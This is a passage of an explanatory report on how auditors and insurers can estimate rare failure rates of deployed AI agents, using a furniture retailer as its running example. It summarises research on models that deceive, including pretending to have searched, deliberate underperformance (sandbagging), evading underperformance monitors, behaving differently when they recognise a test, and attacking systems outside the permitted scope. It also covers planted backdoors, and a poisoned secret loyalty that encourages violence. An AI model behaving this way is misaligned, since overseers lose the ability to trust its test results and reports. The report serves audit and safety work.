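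Repeating the same prompt can reveal failures that a single try misses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. When the model gave its single most likely answer, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. Across 10,000 sampled answers per request, it complied at least once with 74% of them. An auditor with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between more prompts and more tries per prompt. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) studies how to pick which prompts to test further after a few tries without a failure.

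### Graders that miss failures

When there are thousands of tests, another language model usually decides which answers are failures. If this grader catches only a share s of the failures, the auditor sees a failure rate of p × s, and the bound on the true rate p becomes 3/(n × s). For example, if the grader finds no failures in 3,000 tests but would miss half of all wrong refunds, the bound doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%.

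The auditor can estimate s by planting known failures among the answers and counting how many the grader flags. This works for mistakes like the planted ones. If the grader wrongly accepts 60 days as the shop's return period, it will approve every answer with that mistake, however many tests the auditor runs. Angell and colleagues add that a capable, misaligned model might produce harmful answers that evade the grader.

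Graders also raise false alarms. A grader that wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000 will produce about three false alarms in 3,000 tests of a perfect agent, which a person can check quickly. In 3 million tests it will produce about 3,000.

### Test conversations and real ones

The bound describes conversations like the ones the auditor tested. Kaur compared AdvBench and another public set of harmful requests, HarmBench, with 9,089 real messages from chatbot users. Measured by the words they share, test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. An auditor could run a million of these prompts without a failure and still have no bound on the failure rate in ordinary use, because real customers might mostly ask the kind of question that the test set lacks. (The real messages came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how far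 the test prompts are from real attacks.)

The obvious remedy is to test with real conversations, as Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers ran the same grader on real traffic to check the forecast.

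When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, the replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time. Prompts that OpenAI had collected because they had caused trouble before were right 54% of the time, which is close to chance. The replays had less of an advantage over simply assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, they were more accurate than that assumption in only 11 of 20 categories, and their average error was no lower. They also greatly underestimated "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and pretends to have searched. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2 after release, about 21 times the prediction. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the test set-up and the real one.

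Outside auditors don't have OpenAI's logs, so the researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations people had with ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, and correctly showed which of two models was better 64% of the time. This accuracy is enough to catch a large problem but poor for much else. The retailer could get better estimates by giving its auditor past chats between customers and human staff, which contain the returns questions that WildChat mostly lacks.

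The rule of three also applies to replayed conversations. Williams and colleagues note that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a replay of one million. Even a realistic test can mislead if the model detects it and deliberately behaves differently. Every bound applies only to the version of the model that the auditor tested.

### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

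Plain sampling records only whether each test failed, so it ignores near misses. An agent that came close to failing on 50 of 3,000 prompts is more worrying than one that never came close, even if neither failed a test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses near misses to forecast failures in a much larger deployment.

The researchers start by measuring, for each test prompt, the probability p that the model gives the harmful answer. They convert p to a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out very small probabilities. Then they take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to predict the height of rare floods, suggests that these points often lie close to a straight line. The researchers extend the line to estimate, for example,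 the score that only one prompt in 90,000 will exceed.

They tested the method on Claude models with simulated requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true highest probability in 86% of cases. Across all their settings they did so in 72% of cases, and the forecasts were too low 34% of the time. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular sentence, which requires grey-box access because the auditor has to see word probabilities. A black-box auditor can estimate the probabilities by running each prompt many times, but when the researchers tried this they needed 100 or more answers to each of 10,000 prompts. They also counted any answer that contained a keyword such as "bleach" as useful to a poisoner, so a warning against mixing bleach with vinegar would have counted.

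The method's main weakness is its assumption that deployment will bring more of the same kinds of prompt. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows what happens when that assumption is false. If one prompt in 500 belongs to a dangerous type, a test set of 50 will probably contain none, and the line will describe only the harmless ones. Schwarzer and Niekum tested eleven models on real WildChat prompts marked as toxic, scoring each prompt by the chance that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven. Errors in this direction should worry insurers because they understate the risk. Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model until its worst failures fall on the line, which reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments. Only someone with the weights can do that, and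 the largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters.

### Making rare failures common

Auditors can also use importance sampling, which means making the model fail more often and then correcting the estimate to account for that. Suppose an auditor alters a copy of the retailer's model until one answer in ten contains dangerous advice about fixing a bookcase to a wall. The auditor then computes how much less likely the original model was to write each dangerous answer. If it was 100,000 times less likely in every case, the original's failure rate is one tenth divided by 100,000, or one in a million. The auditor can estimate this from a few hundred answers instead of 3 million.

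In practice the correction differs from answer to answer, and the estimate is accurate only if the altered copy fails in the same ways as the original. If the original sometimes recommends the wrong screws and sometimes the wrong wall, but the copy only gets the screws wrong, the estimate will leave out the wrong-wall failures.

An early version of this idea for language models altered the prompts. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often a random prompt would make a very small model choose a particular next word. They searched for prompts that produced the word and corrected for how unusual those prompts were. On their scale, the average error was between 2.2 and 3.3, compared with 6.5 to 6.9 for a constant guess. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) found that, for the rarest words,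 this kind of search often turns up no prompt at all. The estimate then falls to zero, which an underwriter could easily mistake for a sign that the model is very safe.

Several groups have extended the approach in 2026, mostly by altering the model and keeping the prompt fixed.

| Method | How it gets more failures | Reported result | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Pushes the model's activations towards harmful answers | Rates near 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, with 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain sampling | Weights |
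| Reichherzer and colleagues | Reverses the change that safety training made to the word probabilities | Rates down to about 1 in 100,000 from about 1,000 graded answers; 37 of 41 estimates within a factor of three | All word probabilities, from the model before and after safety training |
| Yang and colleagues | Retrains a copy of the model to fail often | Rates down to 1 in a billion; for rates below 1 in 10 million, typically within a factor of 16 | Weights |
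| Kim and colleagues | Learns which inputs cause most failures and asks more of them | Usually 1 to 17 times fewer tests than plain sampling, and 156 times fewer in one case | Queries only |

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate the rates of the rarest events, but only on models of at most 2.6 billion parameters, far smaller than anything the retailer would rent. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, worked mainly with an 8-billion-parameter model trained to write secure code. They measure the failure rate in an amplified version of the model, where failures are more common, and extrapolate to the real one. A related post on the forum LessWrong, *predicting rare llm failures with 30 fewer rollouts*, drew an objection that applies to any such extrapolation.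 If the amplified model insults people only with "numbskull" and the real one sometimes says "buffoon", the trend will reflect only the first word and badly underestimate the rate of insults. Reichherzer and colleagues see a milder form of this problem in longer code, where failures take several forms and amplification does not always reproduce them all.

An estimate for a fixed prompt also may not hold when the prompt is reworded. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword harmful requests without trying to deceive. For Phi-4, a Microsoft model, one rewording raised the probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. An auditor who wants the retailer's annual failure rate would have to repeat the estimate for a large sample of customers' messages.

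The retailer's auditor has only black-box access to the rented model, so it can use just one of the four methods. Kim and colleagues tested this method on school maths problems with interchangeable names and numbers, and found that failures were concentrated in certain versions. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of the errors by OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. The auditor could vary the product, the price and the days since delivery, find which combinations cause wrong refunds, test those more often, and correct the estimated failure rate for how rare they are among real customers.

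The saving would probably be modest because the retailer's customers get one answer each, with no majority vote to filter out random slips. Kim and colleagues got their factor of 156 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite when each test took the majority vote of 16 answers. With a vote of four answers, the saving on the same problem nearly vanished.

### Attack success rates

A red team is a group of testers who try to make a system fail, and it usually reports an attack success rate, the share of attacks that worked. The failure rate in actual use also depends on how often customers attack. If only one of the retailer's customers in 50,000 makes a serious attempt to trick the agent, and a fifth of these attempts succeed, attacks will cause less than one wrong refund a year, compared with 40,000 if the agent failed with 20% of all customers.

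The success rate also depends heavily on how the red team worked. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many comparisons of attack success rates are "apples-to-oranges". *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) notes that the rate changes with the number of attempts, the model's settings and the templates used, and that researchers have not agreed on what counts as a success. A team that tries each attack 100 times and counts it as successful if any attempt works will get a much higher rate than a team that tries each attack once.

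When an expert red teamer sends 100 messages, each adapted to the last reply, and finds nothing, Kaur counts this as one trial rather than 100 independent ones, so the rule of three doesn't apply to the 100 messages. The strength of the evidence depends on how well the campaign distinguishes unsafe systems from acceptable ones. If it would break 90% of unsafe agents and 10% of acceptable ones, finding nothing multiplies the odds that the agent is acceptable by nine. If it would break 85% of acceptable agents rather than 10%, the odds are multiplied by only 1.5. To find out how well its methods distinguish the two, a red team has to try them on a system it knows is unsafe, and Kaur reports that developers almost never publish the result.

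Automated searches for a prompt that breaks the system have the same limitation. Jones and colleagues point out that these searches can find failures too rare to occur in practice and can miss common ones by searching in the wrong place. They are more useful for judging severity. Estimating the share of customers who attack the agent requires the retailer's logs, and that share can change quickly. Once someone posts a message that reliably produces refunds, thousands of people can copy it, and the red team's 20% becomes a better guide to the following week's failure rate than any test with ordinary complaints.

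## Behaviour that testing does not reveal

If the retailer's agent handles 3,000 test complaints without a wrong refund, the auditor can put its failure rate below 0.1%, provided the agent treats customers as it treated the auditor. It might not, for three reasons. Someone may have trained the model to have a trigger or an objective that no test happens to set off. The model may recognise a test and behave differently during it. Or the company that runs the system may handle the auditor's questions differently from customers', even though the model itself conceals nothing.

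These behaviours differ in who or what is responsible and in the remedy they need, so grouping them all as deception is misleading. Asking what would change if the auditor posed as an ordinary customer helps to tell them apart.

| | Hidden trigger or objective | Test recognition | Special treatment of auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the cause lies | In the weights, through the developer or somebody who tampered with the training | In what the model has learned about the look of a test | In the company's software or staff |
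| Does the developer have to know? | No | No | Whoever runs the system does |
| Effect of posing as a customer | None, unless the auditor stumbles on the trigger | Helps if the questions also read like a customer's | Largely removes the problem |
| Effect of seeing the weights | Sometimes exposes it | Can show recognition that the model does not write out | None, if customers get a different model |

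### Triggers that no efficient search can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a bank's loan approval model to show how an outside firm hired to train it could keep secret control after delivery. The firm plants a backdoor, a mechanism that changes the model's decision when the input carries a secret signal. It can then sell applicants a tiny change to their forms, perhaps in the last digits of the amount they ask for, that guarantees approval. Everyone else gets the decision that a model without the backdoor would have made.

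Goldwasser and colleagues' most general construction uses digital signatures, the technique that lets a phone check that a software update comes from the manufacturer. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature, but anyone can check one. The altered model departs from its normal decision only when the input carries a valid signature, so a tester would have to forge a signature to find a form on which the altered model and the honest one disagree. The researchers prove that no tester with a feasible amount of computing power can find such a form, even by querying both models side by side. Collecting doctored forms doesn't help the tester make a new one.

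The proof assumes that nobody can forge the signatures in feasible time. This assumption is unproven, though much of internet security depends on it.

The result is consistent with the rule of three. An ordinary applicant's data will almost never contain a valid signature by accident, so 3,000 tests without a failure still put an upper limit on the failure rate for this group. The tests do not show how often somebody with the key will cause a failure on purpose.

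Even an auditor who has the weights and the training data can be unable to rule out a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe backdoors that a dishonest firm could plant while following the agreed training method on the agreed data, by tampering only with the random numbers that the method uses. To tell the result from an honest model, the auditor would have to solve mathematical problems that researchers believe to be intractable. These constructions cover only two simple kinds of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer, so they do not prove that a white-box audit of a large language model must fail.

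Some remedies do not require detecting the backdoor, but each has a limitation. The buyer can train the model a little further, but the signature backdoor survives this. The buyer can add random noise to every input to mask the backdoor signal, but this works only if the buyer knows roughly how large the signal is. The firm could also prove cryptographically that it ran the agreed training method with properly random numbers. This makes training much more expensive, and it suits a client who already knows how to train the model and buys only computing power, whereas the furniture retailer buys the expertise too. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to accept the risk of a backdoor. An underwriter would learn more about that risk by asking who trained the model and who could have interfered than by ordering more tests.

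### Games between model builders and auditors

Hidden behaviours in real models may be much cruder than a cryptographic backdoor, so researchers have measured how well auditors find them. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and another team tries to discover it.

In 2025, Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues ran an auditing game with a model that had a hidden objective. According to Goyal and colleagues' summary, a team with the weights and training data uncovered the objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. This supports the case for deeper access, but the result alone doesn't show whether an auditor needs the weights, the training data or both.

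Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, focused on auditors who can only send queries. They trained the open model Qwen 2.5, at 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, to favour one politician. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would help this politician, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. The researchers also trained the models to refuse when the user was not extreme or the politician was someone else.

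The secret behaviour appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it, at all three sizes. It appeared in at most one in 40 conversations with the trigger politician but no extreme views, and in at most one in 100 with a different politician. In ordinary chats, the trained models were almost indistinguishable from the originals.

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models with five black-box techniques, which included asking the model outright about its loyalties, starting its answer for it, and having it write both sides of a conversation. They repeated the audit with different amounts of inside knowledge. Every technique had a 0% detection rate on every model when the auditor knew only that models can have hidden objectives, when the auditor was looking specifically for a secret loyalty, and when the auditor knew which kind of user would trigger it. Detection succeeded only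 when the auditor knew which politician the model favoured, and the highest rate was 17%.

Each of these rates comes from just 30 answers, and 30 clean answers alone show only that a technique works less than about 10% of the time. But the zeros recurred across all the models and techniques, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. An automated auditor, an AI agent that holds whole test conversations, also failed to tell the trained models from the originals until it knew both the politician and the trigger. Even then the evidence was unclear, because the smallest model, without any secret training, gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its audits.

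The auditor has difficulty guessing what to look for. Suppose somebody had trained the retailer's agent to push one supplier's sofas, but only on customers who mention a particular occasion, such as a wedding. With 200 suppliers and 50 occasions, the auditor would have 10,000 combinations to try, and 20 conversations for each would make 200,000. Lamerton and Roger consider this kind of search prohibitively expensive with elaborate AI-run audits. Simple conversations at two cents each would cost $4,000 in total, but the auditor would miss the behaviour if the list left out the right supplier or occasion.

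Monitoring the training data worked better. The researchers mixed poisoned conversations into harmless ones, with the poisoned ones making up about 3% to 12.5% of the data. The resulting models still showed the secret behaviour in 56% to 65% of the conversations meant to trigger it. Another language model then rated how worrying 100 random conversations from each mixture were. In the mixture with the most poison, five of the seven conversations given the highest rating were poisoned, compared with one of three in the mixture with the least.

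These numbers are tiny, and probably fewer than half of the poisoned conversations in each sample received the highest rating. Still, one suspicious conversation is enough to start an investigation, and the auditor learns the politician's name from it. Lamerton and Roger warn that more sophisticated attackers can construct training data that looks harmless to such a monitor.

This defence depends on the developer, because the retailer's auditor never sees the training data. The developer may itself have been a victim of data poisoning. Lamerton and Roger cite research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters, and other research in which backdoors survived safety training. A developer's honest statement that it planted no backdoor therefore doesn't rule one out, and an insurer would also want to know how the developer screened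 its data.

Auditors can also wrongly accuse honest models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which means hiding an ability by doing badly on purpose. A team of three or four people at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and partner organisations trained five versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. Two scored poorly unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were honest but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 hours of work, the auditors classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagger and accused all three honest models.

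The auditors had relied heavily on reading transcripts and trying different prompts, and the other team had defeated both methods by training the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model. Probes that read the model's activations did better, but the odd habits set off false alarms. The auditors then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models further. Training on one worked example of a test question restored the full ability of every sandbagger, but it also raised the scores of some honest models, so the auditors still classified only two of five models correctly. With one team of auditors and so few models, Taylor and colleagues cannot estimate a general detection rate. They recommend training the sandbagging away without first establishing whether it is there. An outside auditor can do this only if the developer lets customers fine-tune the model.

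### Models that recognise a test

A model can behave differently in an audit even if nobody deliberately built that behaviour into it. Language models learn from text that includes discussions of AI testing, and they can often tell a test from real use. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model questions such as whether the conversation was a real task or an assessment. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.50 would mean guessing. Within each family of closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the newest version scored highest.

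These figures measure how well a model can identify tests when asked to. A model with this ability may not consider whether it is being tested while it handles a customer complaint. Li and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper limit, though the limit would be too low if a model hid its ability. They also found that the results depend on the choice of questions and on which model produced the real-use transcripts, so small differences between models mean little.

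Developers and their outside testers look for signs that a model recognises a test without being prompted, usually by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 reasoned about how the grading worked in 48% of samples. In 14%, it recognised that the test concerned its alignment, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developers intend. A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model. Apollo, which tests models for several developers, also examined Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and could not rule out that the model's low deception rates came partly from its awareness of the tests, according to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025).

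Anthropic declined to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios involving blackmail and attempted murder because the model so often mentioned that it was in a test, according to a company passage that the programmer Willison (2025) quotes on his blog.

Models in 2026 still recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 often does so and does not always say it. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models did. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo's testers found that Astra wrote about being in a test in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Given this awareness and the three days it had for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

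Reading a model's reasoning catches only part of this. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also looked for internal signals of suspicion in the activations. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings, 6.5% of the model's turns showed such signals with nothing in the text, 0.8% mentioned a test without the signals, and 0.3% had both. An auditor who saw only the text would have missed about six out of every seven of these turns. (Another 9.4% were ambiguous.)

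Written reasoning may also become less informative. OpenAI measured how often models followed instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of medium length, Astra did so 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test without getting caught, the model evaded even monitors designed to detect deliberate underperformance.

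### What recognition does to a failure rate

A model's ability to recognise a test matters to an insurer only if it changes what the model does. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which strengthening or weakening a model's internal signals of test awareness changed its behaviour on safety tests. Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In simulated hacking exercises, the UK AI Security Institute found that Astra sometimes attacked systems outside the permitted scope while reasoning that the environment might be fake. The testers could not tell how much this reasoning had influenced its behaviour. If Astra attacks such systems only when it correctly believes they are simulated, the result overstates the danger in real use.

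Apollo's data on GPT-5 are less clear. The model covertly misbehaved less often when it recognised that it was being tested, but Apollo attributes this overall pattern to differences between the test scenarios.

A cautious auditor can allow for recognition by assuming that the model never fails a test it recognises. If it recognises a share r of n clean tests, only n × (1 − r) are informative, and the rule of three gives a bound on the failure rate of 3/(n × (1 − r)). With 3,000 tests and Apollo's recognition rate of 41.1%, about 1,770 informative tests remain and the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.17%, an increase an underwriter could easily accept.

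The calculation is much less reassuring if the agent mainly recognises the tests that matter most. A staged complaint about a late delivery looks like a real one, but a staged question about fixing a heavy bookcase above a child's bed may look like a safety test. If the agent recognised every question of that kind, the auditor would have 3,000 clean tests but no evidence about the failure that accounts for nearly all of the retailer's expected loss. The auditor should therefore report how often the agent recognises each type of test. Li and colleagues recommend publishing recognition scores beside safety results as standard practice.

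The better remedy is to make the tests more realistic, and replaying real conversations helps. OpenAI gave Astra 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, with simulated tools. The simulated records were close to real ones. A judge shown one of each and asked to pick the real one chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that the two were indistinguishable. Even so, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. The need for realism is another reason for the retailer to give its auditor past chats with human staff, spelling mistakes included.

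### Companies that treat auditors differently

A company can mislead an auditor about an ordinary model by giving false explanations of its decisions. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares a remote AI service to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but tells them it is because of their shoes. The service uses a discriminatory rule to make its decision, then constructs an acceptable rule that would have given the same decision for that person and presents it as the explanation. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that the person cannot detect the lie from a single explanation, because it is consistent with everything the person can see.

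Campaigners catch bouncers who lie about racial discrimination by sending two people who differ only in skin colour. The same approach works on a remote service in principle, since false explanations must eventually contradict each other. But when Le Merrer and Trédan tried this with a credit-scoring model, they found that a tester had little chance of detecting a contradiction. The retailer's agent could also give false reasons for refusing refunds, which is one more argument against relying on its explanations.

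Companies sometimes watch their auditors. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public ad library, which regulators in Japan were searching for scams. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the regulators' keywords, ran the same searches and deleted the ads that came up, which made the platform look cleaner than it was.

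A company may be able to pass an audit by falsifying very few answers. Suppose the rules allow a gap of 5 percentage points between the refund rates of two groups of customers, and a retailer's true gap is 6 points. If the auditor sends 400 complaints, 200 from each group, each altered answer moves one group's rate by half a point, so altering two answers can bring the gap down to the allowed 5 points. In general, the company has to change at least (true gap − allowed gap) × (size of the smaller group) answers, so audits that include few members of a minority are the easiest to cheat.

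The company can also answer honestly during the audit and change the system afterwards. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, study a company that may switch models as long as the new one gives the same answers to the questions the auditor asked. If the model is flexible enough to fit any pattern of answers, the answer to one question does not help predict the answer to another, and no method of choosing questions beats picking them at random. In their experiments with classical models on tables of data, the more flexible models were harder to audit. Large language models are far more flexible than these, but the proof concerns yes/no decisions and has not been extended to conversations.

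An auditor who has only a single official channel cannot tell whether customers get the same answers. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that any manipulation that meets the fairness threshold is undetectable in this situation. In the paper's words, the audit "concludes on the compliance of the interface, not the platform." Goyal and colleagues found with swapped answers that yes/no answers leave especially little to check.

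Disclosing training data and code helps auditors catch some kinds of cheating. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) distinguishes a company that edits a model's parameters by hand from one that trains many models and submits whichever looks best. An auditor with the data and code can catch the editing. The selection can go undetected even if the auditor fully retrains the model, because the submitted model did come from that data and code. For an auditor to catch it, the company would have to register its plan for choosing a model before it starts.

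### Undercover questions

The most direct countermeasure is for the auditor to pose as a customer, so that the company cannot recognise the auditor and treat it differently. The auditor asks questions from ordinary accounts, at ordinary times and in ordinary language, and compares the answers with those from the official channel.

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues add check questions to an official audit. The auditor already knows the true answers to these, perhaps from asking the same questions through the public service. If the company falsifies m of n answers and cannot recognise the k checks, the chance of catching it is 1 − (1 − m/n)^k. With 50 checks in an audit of 400 questions, a company that alters two answers would be caught 22% of the time, and one that alters 40 would be caught more than 99% of the time.

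An auditor can make cheating harder by having the company answer a much larger set of questions and then reading only some of the answers. A cryptographic technique called private information retrieval keeps the company from learning which ones. To be confident of passing, a dishonest company has to alter many more answers, and each alteration adds to the risk of discovery. The scheme suits a regulator who can oblige the company to take part. It would not by itself expose a company that answered the whole set with a cleaner model than the one the public uses, so the auditor would still need to check answers from the public service.

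An auditor can also use prior knowledge to detect tampering. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), the auditor works out in advance which sets of answers are plausible and treats an unlikely set as a sign of tampering. An auditor with several years of the retailer's refund decisions could notice that the agent is more even-handed than those decisions would suggest. This works only while the company does not know what the auditor expects.

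Undercover testing would be feasible for the retailer, but only on a small scale. The managers can agree to it beforehand without learning the dates or accounts. The agent looks up orders, though, so each tester needs a real one, and someone has to buy a lamp and return it. A hundred undercover conversations without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 3%. If five of them fail after a clean official audit of 3,000 conversations, the official audit differed in some way from the undercover tests, although the cause may be an innocent mismatch in the set-up.

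Auditors can more easily hide a test from the developer. Requests from the retailer's agent reach the developer's servers as ordinary business traffic, so a developer that wanted to favour auditors would first have to work out which of the retailer's conversations were tests. Hundreds of complaints written from the same template would make the tests easy to identify. Attestation addresses the same problem differently, by tying an answer to a particular model.

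An auditor may also collude with the company it audits. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) deals with an auditor who does this by reporting invented answers. A cryptographic proof that the auditor did the arithmetic correctly doesn't help, because the inputs were false. The paper proposes comparing each auditor's new reports with its earlier ones. An insurer that suspects its applicant's auditor could also commission a few dozen undercover conversations of its own with the model.

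### Ordinary errors and concealed ones

An underwriter might object that focusing on behaviour that tests miss is a distraction, because most insured losses will come from ordinary mistakes like the refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented. There are still too few claims on record to tell whether this is right.

OpenAI's simulation with 54,218 coding tasks gives some indirect support. Its monitor flagged milder misbehaviour, such as overstating success, in 13.6% of Astra's tasks. It flagged 34 tasks, about one in 1,600, for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as using a password-like credential without permission. It flagged none as part of a broader misaligned plan. The serious cases that OpenAI describes look like reckless shortcuts taken to finish a job. But the monitor may have missed some misbehaviour, and coding for OpenAI's staff is very different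 from selling furniture.

The objection is probably right about hidden triggers when only one policy is considered. The retailer's ordinary errors cost an expected $410,000 a year. A trigger that caused a $20 million loss would have to go off about once every 50 years to cost as much. At that rate, with a policy limit of $1 million, it would cost the insurer only $20,000 a year, about a tenth of what the bookcase claims cost. The comparison changes if thousands of policyholders rent the model containing the trigger, because the insurer may then have to pay the full limit on many policies at once.

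The objection fails for the other two causes, test recognition and special treatment of auditors, because both can hide ordinary errors too. Suppose the agent gives dangerous bookcase advice in one of every million conversations when it recognises a test, and in five of every million with customers. The retailer would then face about one such claim a year instead of one every five years. The insurer would pay out its full limit in about 63% of years, but would have priced the policy for 18%. An auditor who held a hundred undercover conversations would almost certainly not detect the difference.

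## Whether the audited model is the one in use

Suppose the retailer's auditor finishes in March, with 3,000 official tests and 100 undercover tests, all clean. These results describe the agent as it was in March. By June the developer may have replaced the model but kept its name, and the retailer may have rewritten its returns page. The insurance runs until the following March, and the insurer may not hear of either change.

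### What can change after an audit

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) use the title phrase for changes to a deployed system that alter what users get without public notice. Many such changes leave the model's weights unchanged.

| What changes | Who can change it | Possible effect on the retailer's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Developer | A new model behind the same name reads the returns policy more generously |
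| Compression (storing weights with fewer digits to save money) | Developer, or a company that hosts the model | More slips in counting the days since delivery |
| Routing (which model handles which request) | Developer or host | A cheaper model answers at busy times |
| Instructions | Retailer or vendor; the developer may add its own | The rule against promising delivery dates disappears |
| Retrieved documents | Retailer | The agent quotes last year's returns page |
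| Tools | Retailer or vendor | The refund tool accepts larger amounts |
| Filters | Developer, host or retailer | Requests for other customers' addresses get through |

The retailer knows about its own changes, though its insurer may not. The retailer often cannot tell when the developer has made changes. Developers commonly sell a model under a general name, which points to whichever version they currently recommend, and under a dated or numbered name for one fixed version. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while it made ten documented releases under that name. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine developers. All of them offered dated or numbered names, but only five documented one that customers could pin to stay on the same version, and only two published which version each general name currently pointed to.

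The retailer should use a fixed name if it can get one. Even then, the filters, routing or compression could change without the retailer knowing, and a fixed name doesn't protect against accidents. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues note in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) that in 2025 bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, although they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak. The same year, rogue employees or bad updates changed the instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok in three incidents. An insurance policy can require the retailer to report changes, but the retailer can't report a change that the developer has missed.

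Nor can the insurer lean on the developer's published safety tests without some trust. Seven of the nine developers published safety measurements, yet none gave outsiders a way to check that the model answering their requests was the one in the published results. Anthropic came closest, because it named the fixed version it had tested. Even there, some of the figures for dangerous abilities were the highest across several internal versions, including some without safeguards. (One person scored the developers, from public documents and ordinary access, so the results show what developers disclose. They don't show how often models change.)

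### Comparing two sets of answers

Many companies rent out models whose weights the developer has published. If the retailer uses one of these, its auditor can run a genuine copy and compare the answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turns this comparison into a statistical test.

1. Choose a set of prompts. The researchers used 25, each asking the model to continue a passage from Wikipedia.
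2. Collect about ten answers per prompt from the genuine copy and ten from the rented service, with the same settings, which makes 250 from each.
3. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which they contain the same token (a word or part of one). Work out the average agreement within the copy's answers, within the service's answers, and between the two sets. If both sets come from one model, the three averages should be about equal. The test score is the sum of the two "within" averages minus twice the "between" average.
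4. Find out how high the score gets by luck. Mix all the answers together, deal them at random into two piles, recompute the score, and repeat this about a thousand times.
5. Raise an alarm if the real score is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones.

The last two steps control false alarms. An unchanged model triggers the alarm only about 5% of the time, however odd its answers are. An auditor who repeats the test every day would still get about 18 false alarms a year. The standard correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. This makes each test stricter, so it needs more answers to catch the same change.

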